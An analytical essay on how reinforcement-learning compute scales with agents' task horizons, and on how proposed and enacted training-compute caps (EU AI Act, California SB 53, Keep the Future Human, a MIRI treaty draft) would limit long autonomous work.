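Proportional growth fits easily, since it would have raised o1's total training compute by less than 60%, while the general trend was a ninefold increase. Growth with the square would have meant a 36-fold increase, four times what the trend allows. It still fits once algorithmic progress is included, and would fit even without it if o1's share had been 0.1% instead of 1%. The overall growth in compute therefore doesn't rule out any row of the table.

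A proportional requirement would become noticeable only once reinforcement learning made up a large part of total training compute. If it makes up half, another 60-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by about 30. If the total grows 3.5-fold a year, that takes 2.7 years, so time horizons would double about every five and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for this reason, in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that the slowdown hadn't begun, although METR's intervals are too wide to reveal a recent change, and outsiders don't know what share of Astra's training compute went to reinforcement learning.

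A match between growth rates can also be misleading. Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year, close to the growth in training compute, but models then had little or no practice on long agent tasks. Better pretraining could have produced the match.

### Figures from individual models

Open models and published experiments give more detail, though on a smaller scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Their experiments used Llama 4 Scout, which activates about 17 billion parameters for each token, and a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA gives the number of rollouts for Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 model.

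| Model | Amount of reinforcement learning | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | Average grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 100,000 GPU-hours, 7,400 updates | Standard limit of 16,384 tokens, including the problem |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 50,000 GPU-hours, 7,100 updates | Same standard limit |
| Nemotron 3 Super | About 1.2 million rollouts | 37 datasets, scored by 21 verifiers |

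These amounts aren't directly comparable because the 100,000 hours for R1-Zero were on NVIDIA's H800 chips, while Khatri and colleagues used the much faster GB200. The 3.75% also appears to be a share of GPU-hours. GPUs do little arithmetic while generating long rollouts, so the share of FLOP is probably lower.

At the study's standard batch size of 768, the 7,400 updates on the smaller model would use about 5.7 million rollouts. If each rollout reached the standard length limit, training would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP under the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter, roughly 1/400 of the compute in the running example. The running example uses more compute despite having only 3.2 million rollouts because its model is 12 times larger and its rollouts are 60 times longer.

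Nemotron's 1.2 million rollouts could represent very different amounts of compute, since they would contain 20 times as many tokens at 200,000 tokens each as at 10,000. Estimating a + b would require data from several models on how much a given amount of reinforcement learning extended their time horizons, and none of the rows includes this.

### The saturating curve of ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how performance depends on compute. They describe it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off:

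R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R_0 the success rate at the start, and R_C the success rate after using C. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In this example, the ceiling is 61%, the value the curve gives for their best method. The other values are invented: a start of 25%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The model reaches 43% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 57.7% after 40,000 and 60.6% after 400,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds almost 15 percentage points, and the second adds only about three.

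Khatri and colleagues tested whether the early part of a training run using their method, ScaleRL, predicts the rest. They measured success on 1,000 maths problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted a curve to the results, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched performance up to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully extrapolated to 45,000.

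Most of the design choices tested changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling but barely changed the ceiling itself. These included the curriculum, penalties for long answers, and the way the algorithm normalises rewards. Other choices did move the ceiling, including the batch size and the formula for the weight updates. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

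A curriculum that affects only efficiency can still determine whether training is feasible. If a model almost never completes the long tasks, C_mid may lie far beyond any budget, and the developer will never get near the ceiling. The experiments behind the finding used maths problems with a common length limit, so they didn't test a move from hour-long to week-long jobs. Khatri and colleagues found that their curves remained predictive when they raised the limit to 32,768 tokens, but that is still a short rollout for an agent.

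They measure compute in GPU-hours, so their efficiency gains may not carry over to a FLOP count. One of the largest gains came from asynchronous training, and they attribute it to less idle time. Keeping a GPU busy saves hours but doesn't necessarily save any FLOP.

### Ord's million-fold estimate

Ord reads the evidence much more pessimistically. He estimates that developers would have to increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold for a gain as large as one step in the series from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

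His calculation starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME maths competition as compute rises about 100-fold. In one, the model uses more compute on each answer, and accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%. In the other, OpenAI uses more compute for reinforcement learning, and accuracy rises from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 roughly fits this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

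Ord notes that each GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, the same gain would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

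Ord thinks developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute by about that much by October 2025, while at most doubling total training compute. The total rose so little because reinforcement learning had started from almost no compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it raises the total 5.5-fold, and a million-fold increase is infeasible. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add relatively little to the total.

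The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs, because errors in the slopes become errors in the exponent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that Ord reads slopes from only a few points. It adds that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO on comparable tests. In the sigmoid formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes an increase in compute of

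16^(1/B)

so doubling B turns a 10,000-fold requirement into a 100-fold one. With the rest of Ord's reasoning unchanged, the million-fold estimate would fall to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI cautions that the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over. But it also expects that OpenAI had little reason to optimise the early runs, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the bill, and that better and more varied tasks have since made the slope steeper.

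Ord argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to use longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. A commenter replied that this training can raise the level at which extra reasoning stops helping, so an untrained model given 100 times as long to think might never match the trained one. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning has made possible some tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of reasoning, including many of METR's. A developer who wants longer autonomy may therefore have to pay for training even where longer reasoning looks cheaper on a chart.

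### When rollouts lengthen during training

A further objection, which Ord accepted, concerns his explanation for the shallow slope. He had linked it to his argument that a pass-or-fail score contains very little information per token. But if reinforcement learning took a constant 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same progress, the line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right without becoming flatter. The line flattens only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

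Lengthening rollouts would have that effect. Suppose each update uses the same number of rollouts, and their length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far. After n updates, the total number of tokens is proportional to

1 + 2 + ... + n ≈ n²/2

so 100 times the compute buys only 10 times as many updates. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. More generally, if length grows as n^k, compute grows as n^(k+1).

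R1-Zero's average length rose fairly steadily from 500 to 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 updates. The first 8,000 updates took about 51 times as many tokens as the first 800. The formula gives 100 times as many because it assumes that length starts at zero.

This could account for a factor of two in the exponent. Ord's figure of a million is 100 cubed, so his exponent is 3, and a factor of 1.5 would remain unexplained. The commenter who raised the objection guessed that the true exponent was between 1.5 and 2, which would mean that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also blamed overfitting, which happens when a model is trained too long on too few kinds of task. Better data can reduce it.

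The calculation supports only part of the pessimistic case about training on long tasks. The additional compute comes from the length of each rollout (the exponent a), while the number of rollouts per update stays the same. Developers can also limit this compute, as Khatri and colleagues did by cutting off answers that ran too long.

Models may also need fewer tokens over time for the same work. In April 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. If long agent tasks follow the same pattern, a task horizon ten times as long won't require rollouts ten times as long.

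### Why horizons grew so fast

Time horizons could have grown because developers spent more on reinforcement learning, because learning became more efficient, because pretrained models improved, or because skills from short tasks transferred to long ones. More spending is compatible with any values of a and b. More efficient learning reduces the compute needed at a given length without necessarily changing how that compute grows with length. Transfer reduces the number of long rollouts needed and so lowers b. Better pretrained models could have either of these effects.

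The best evidence against spending as the main cause of the recent acceleration comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted.

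AI assistance could reduce the compute needed for learning by helping researchers find better algorithms or build more environments. But METR's conclusion concerns only the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, and that growth may still account for much of the progress that would have happened without the acceleration. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the figure is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

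Pretrained models have probably improved too. One way to check is to make a model answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, so that it can't benefit from a long rollout. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this with 43 benchmarks. It found that GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes and that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, although Astra was close to the top of the scale. The earlier study's median forecast had been 7 minutes by 2028.

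Even 15 minutes would be a fivefold jump over GPT-5.5. According to Faisal, METR's measure only stayed on trend over the same period, so the two measures don't move together closely. The test also can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because reinforcement learning may improve immediate answers too. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning hasn't been driving the trend in immediate answers, which may depend on larger models instead.

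Results from OpenAI's own research suggest that task length is only one source of difficulty. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of those twice as long. If doubling a task's length only doubled the number of independent chances to fail, the success rate on the longer tasks would be about 21%. The kind of work made a bigger difference than this doubling in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. The categories may contain tasks of different lengths, which could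 account for part of the gap. Still, a shortage of suitable environments or feedback could explain such a gap at least as well as a shortage of long rollouts.

Work that programs can't easily grade is a harder test of transfer because developers have less opportunity to train on it directly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam finds that at 80% success, the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Skills from gradable tasks evidently carry over to other work less well than METR's main trend might suggest. This evidence doesn't settle whether skills carry over from short gradable tasks to long ones, which determines b.

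Forecasts depend heavily on the answer to that question. The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. The METR note points out that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

A developer could get better data by training several copies of one pretrained model with the same total compute and the same kinds of task, but with different limits on rollout length, and testing them all on week-long jobs. If the copies trained on short rollouts did nearly as well as the others, most of the models' ability on long jobs would be coming from transfer. Repeating the experiment with several compute budgets would show how quickly the compute requirement rises with task horizon. Comparisons between released models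 can't show this, because the pretrained model, the algorithm, the environments and the budget usually change at once.

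## Comparing the estimate with a compute cap

The running example, 3.2 million rollouts of a million tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters, takes about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 2.6 times one proposed compute cap and about 0.25% of another. The comparison also depends on which operations are counted, because changing how failed attempts are counted can by itself change the total by a factor of 90.

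### What the rules count

The best-known compute figures in current law are thresholds that developers may exceed if they take on extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July 2026 amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it.

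The most detailed accounting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data. This includes compute spent on discarded data, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100. The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but a rollout is non-public data that a model generates for training, so the rule seems to cover it.

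Counting discarded data matters most when nearly every attempt fails. In the version of the running example where the model succeeds only 0.004% of the time, training takes 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, almost all of it to generate groups of rollouts that contain no success. Leaving out those groups would lower the count to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission lets developers leave out some other compute, including that used for evaluations, exploratory research and training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model imitates. They can also leave out the compute for training a critic or reward model, although a critic as large as the agent increases the compute for each rollout by at least 75%. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so developers can't apply DeepSeek's discount for 8-bit and 4-bit operations.

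One of the Commission's formulas could mislead a developer with long rollouts. It approximates training compute as 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and treats attention as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. By that test, attention would be negligible for a model with 100 billion parameters at a million tokens. This looks like a mistake in the wording, because the comparison derived earlier uses the model's width rather than its parameter count. With the example's dimensions, full attention takes more compute than the parameters do beyond 120,000 tokens. A developer who relied on the Commission's test at a million tokens could underestimate the compute about ninefold, while estimates under the same guidelines are supposed to be accurate to within 30%.

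California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for certain transparency duties. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

Two proposals would forbid training above a limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) wants to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay's appendixes give an example with caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system. The count covers every computation that could have affected the model's output, traced back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. Failed rollouts would count, since a success in one of them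 would have changed the model. The training of any larger model that supplied synthetic data would also count.

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training here includes any training after pretraining and any training of a model that predates the treaty.

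| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, with 10^23 for post-training |
| Effect of exceeding it | Safety duties | Transparency duties | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Base model's pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, except for models that predate the treaty |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, with its own limit |
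| Synthetic data | Counts unless public | No explicit rule | Counts | No explicit rule |
| Training of a teacher model | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Counts | No explicit rule |

The separate limit on post-training matters most for agents. The running example is entirely post-training, so all of its compute counts toward that limit, and it uses about 26 times the amount allowed. To stay within the limit, a developer could run 3.2 million rollouts of only 39,000 tokens each, or 125,000 rollouts of a million tokens each. The treaty's definition of a training run includes curriculum training, so the stages of a curriculum would presumably count together. But Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding a new model's pretraining and post-training compute into one total.

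### The running example under three caps

Suppose first that a developer can use a whole cap for reinforcement learning, and that only rollout length changes. A cap of 10^24 FLOP then allows about 0.4 million tokens per rollout, 10^25 allows 4 million, and 10^26 allows 39 million. The debugging job described at the beginning used 200,000 tokens for eight hours of human work. If that rate holds for longer tasks, a million tokens correspond to a 40-hour working week, and the three caps allow training on tasks that would take a person about two days, four weeks and nine months.

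The next table compares this estimate with ones based on other assumptions about training. The second row assumes that noisy credit assignment makes the number of rollouts grow in proportion to their length. The third row uses the earlier curriculum, which halves the number of rollouts each time their length doubles. By the time rollouts reach a million tokens, their number has fallen to 50,000 and the whole curriculum has taken 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The number then stays constant, so each further doubling takes another 50,000 rollouts. The last row uses 3.2 million rollouts of about 16,000 tokens and assumes the model can handle longer tasks without training on them.

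| Training method | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward at full length, constant number of rollouts | 0.4 million tokens | 4 million | 39 million |
| Outcome reward at full length, number of rollouts grows with length | 0.6 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| Curriculum with few full-length rollouts | 10 million | 120 million | 1.2 billion |
| Short training only (4 × 10^22 FLOP) | No limit on task length | No limit | No limit |

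With outcome rewards at full length, the lowest cap restricts training to tasks of less than a week. If the number of rollouts grows with their length, even a cap of 10^26 restricts training to tasks of about six weeks. Both rows assume that the model succeeds often enough to learn. If its success rate stays at 0.004%, the compute needed to train on million-token tasks exceeds all three caps.

With the curriculum, a cap of 10^24 still allows practice on ten-week tasks. Under the higher caps, time becomes a problem before compute does. If the model writes 30% of the tokens at 100 tokens per second, one rollout of 1.2 billion tokens takes about six weeks. A hundred updates that each had to wait for new rollouts would take more than 11 years.

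Training on short rollouts fits under every compute limit mentioned so far, including the treaty's limit on post-training. If it works for the tasks that matter, a compute cap limits agents' autonomy only by limiting the base model.

That restraint can be considerable, because most of the rules above count pretraining. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so pretraining alone exceeds a cap of 10^24. A cap of 10^25 leaves 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which reduces the first row's 4 million tokens to 1.6 million. Under a cap of 10^26, pretraining makes little difference.

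A developer under the lowest cap would therefore have to choose a smaller model. Pretraining one with 10 billion active parameters on the same text takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves 4 × 10^23 for rollouts. Leaving out attention, each token takes a tenth of the compute it takes with the larger model, so the remainder is enough for 3.2 million rollouts of 1.6 million tokens. That is the same length the larger model gets under a cap ten times as high. In this example, lowering the cap makes the model smaller but doesn't shorten its rollouts. The estimate doesn't cover whether the smaller model would learn as much from them.

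### How fast efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap

In a post explaining the treaty's thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster rate. The time until a training run fits under the cap is

t = ln(r) / ln(g)

where r is the required compute divided by the cap, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. The second column of results below uses sixfold a year to illustrate a faster rate.

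| Required compute | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times the cap (the running example under 10^24) | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 230 times the cap (0.004% success under 10^24) | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |

Even the least efficient way to train on million-token tasks would fit under the lowest cap within five years. But developers would also want to train on longer tasks in the meantime. If compute grows as the task horizon to the power a + b, then once developers have reached the cap, the longest horizon they can train for doubles every

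(a + b) × ln(2) / ln(g)

years. At threefold a year, that is 7.6 months if compute grows in proportion to horizon and 15 months if it grows with the square. At sixfold, the figures are 4.6 and 9.3 months. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. So if long tasks really do need long practice, a fixed cap could reduce the growth of autonomy to between a quarter and four-fifths of its current speed, but wouldn't stop it.

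These rates may not apply to reinforcement learning, since the threefold estimate comes from language model pretraining. Reinforcement learning for agents is younger and may still have easier improvements left. On the other hand, gains that come only from keeping GPUs busy don't help under a cap. Researchers also made the measured gains while their experiment budgets were growing, so efficiency may improve more slowly if a cap makes large experiments rarer.

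Both proposals address this problem. Under Keep the Future Human, an international agency could lower the limit to offset better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the agency would have to reduce the limit from 10^27 FLOP to about 2 × 10^22 within a decade. Scher and colleagues worry that continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers, which nobody wants to monitor, powerful enough to be dangerous. They therefore also propose restricting research. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

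Such a list might not cover the improvements that matter most for long tasks. The treaty's definition of AI methods mentions data curation, data generation and training algorithms, but not training environments. If developers could keep building better environments and writing better checks for parts of a task, they could need fewer rollouts while using only approved algorithms. Drafters who want a cap to restrain autonomy would have to decide whether a new environment counts as a new method.

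### Models and agents that already exist

A cap can't remove models that developers have already released. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models from before mid-2025 that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, many with openly available weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from using such models, but propose a limit on post-training to prevent large modifications to them.

The number of rollouts that limit allows depends on how many parameters the model activates per token, whatever its total size. The earlier figure of 125,000 rollouts, each a million tokens long, is for a model with 100 billion active parameters. With 5 billion active parameters, each token takes a twentieth of the compute, so the same 10^23 FLOP allow 2.5 million rollouts, nearly as many as in the whole running example.

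Under EU rules, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Adding 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of agent training would pass that threshold for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but not for a model that took 10^25 FLOP.

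Imitation takes far less compute, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in the earlier calculation based on KLong. Even if the compute used to generate the recordings counted and the teacher were the same size as the student, the total would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which the draft treaty requires monitoring.

The two most detailed sets of rules treat this case differently. The EU rules count the compute used to generate private recordings, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Keep the Future Human counts both, so the student's total can never be lower than the teacher's. Counting both more accurately measures the compute behind a skill, but it is harder to apply to public data. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public data.

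Imitation mainly spreads skills that some agent already has. If a cap took effect now, when GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish week-long tasks, other developers could probably approach that level with little compute by imitating it. To go well beyond it, they would need rollouts of their own, or skills that carry over from shorter tasks.

A cap on training compute also doesn't cover compute spent while a model is in use. Leaving out attention, the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process 120 million tokens, a tiny fraction of any cap discussed here. When a program can recognise a correct result, extra attempts can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better use of this compute could weaken their agreement, and say that controlling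 it would require more invasive measures.

The limit on running speed in Keep the Future Human addresses part of this. But an agent with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens per second uses only about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so a system could run five million such agents at once before reaching the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. The limit applies to speed, not duration, so an agent that runs for a year stays as far below it as one that runs at the same speed for an hour. It restricts large numbers of agents and very fast ones, but doesn't directly limit long autonomous work.

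### Would a cap restrain autonomy or general capability?

A compute cap could still limit agents' autonomy even if not every long skill needs millions of rollouts. Suppose that each kind of work has its own mistakes that occur late in a rollout, and that a model needs 50,000 full-length rollouts to learn to avoid them. At a million tokens per rollout, each kind of work takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP then allows training on at most 25 kinds of work, or only two if the rollouts are 10 million tokens long. A developer could still build an agent that manages a software project for months, but not one that does the same in every profession. Current agents do poorly on work that programs can't grade, which suggests that skills don't transfer fully between kinds of work.

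A cap can also delay the first agent in a new area. Its developer has no recordings to imitate and few partial scores, and so is closest to the situation in which almost every attempt fails. Efficiency gains and better environments would eventually reduce the compute required, but some supporters of a cap may only want a delay of a few years. The MIRI proposal needs to hold for longer, possibly decades, so it doesn't rely on the FLOP limits alone.

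However, general knowledge seems harder to obtain under a cap than the ability to work for a long time. Curricula, partial scores, transfer from short tasks and other shortcuts might reduce the compute needed for long-task training. Pretraining needs trillions of tokens, and nobody has a comparable way to split it up or replace most of it. Some useful behaviour may also take very little new information to learn, as the experiment with 13 numbers suggested. Under a low cap, developers might therefore build smaller, less knowledgeable agents that can still work for a long time.

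But persistence depends partly on general capability. Where one mistake ruins a task, tripling the rate of mistakes cuts the time horizon to a third. A smaller model may know less about each step, notice fewer of its own errors and write worse summaries, so limiting model size could shorten the time horizon even with unlimited practice. The size of the reduction depends on how quickly mistakes per step increase as models shrink, and on how many mistakes the agent can repair. If a model a tenth of the size makes only 1.5 times as many mistakes, a tenfold lower cap shortens the time horizon by a third, but if it makes ten times as many, the reduction is nine-tenths.

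A cap well above 10^25 FLOP looks like a weak restraint on autonomy in areas where developers can copy the environment and score the work. It would constrain training in those areas only if developers faced cold starts or if the number of rollouts kept growing with their length. A cap of 10^24 with a separate limit on post-training is a much stronger restraint, because it restricts both the base model and the practice developers can add to it, though it still leaves existing agents and short training available.

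Neither proposal relies on FLOP as its only test of danger. Aguirre concedes in Keep the Future Human that hard limits on compute might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. Under its safety standards, a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence needs an approved safety and security plan before training, even if it is far below the cap. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be capable of before it is trained. Their treaty instead lets inspectors examine checkpoints during monitored runs and pause training if worrying abilities appear. To test whether a model can work autonomously for long periods, those checks could include a few hundred full-length tasks.
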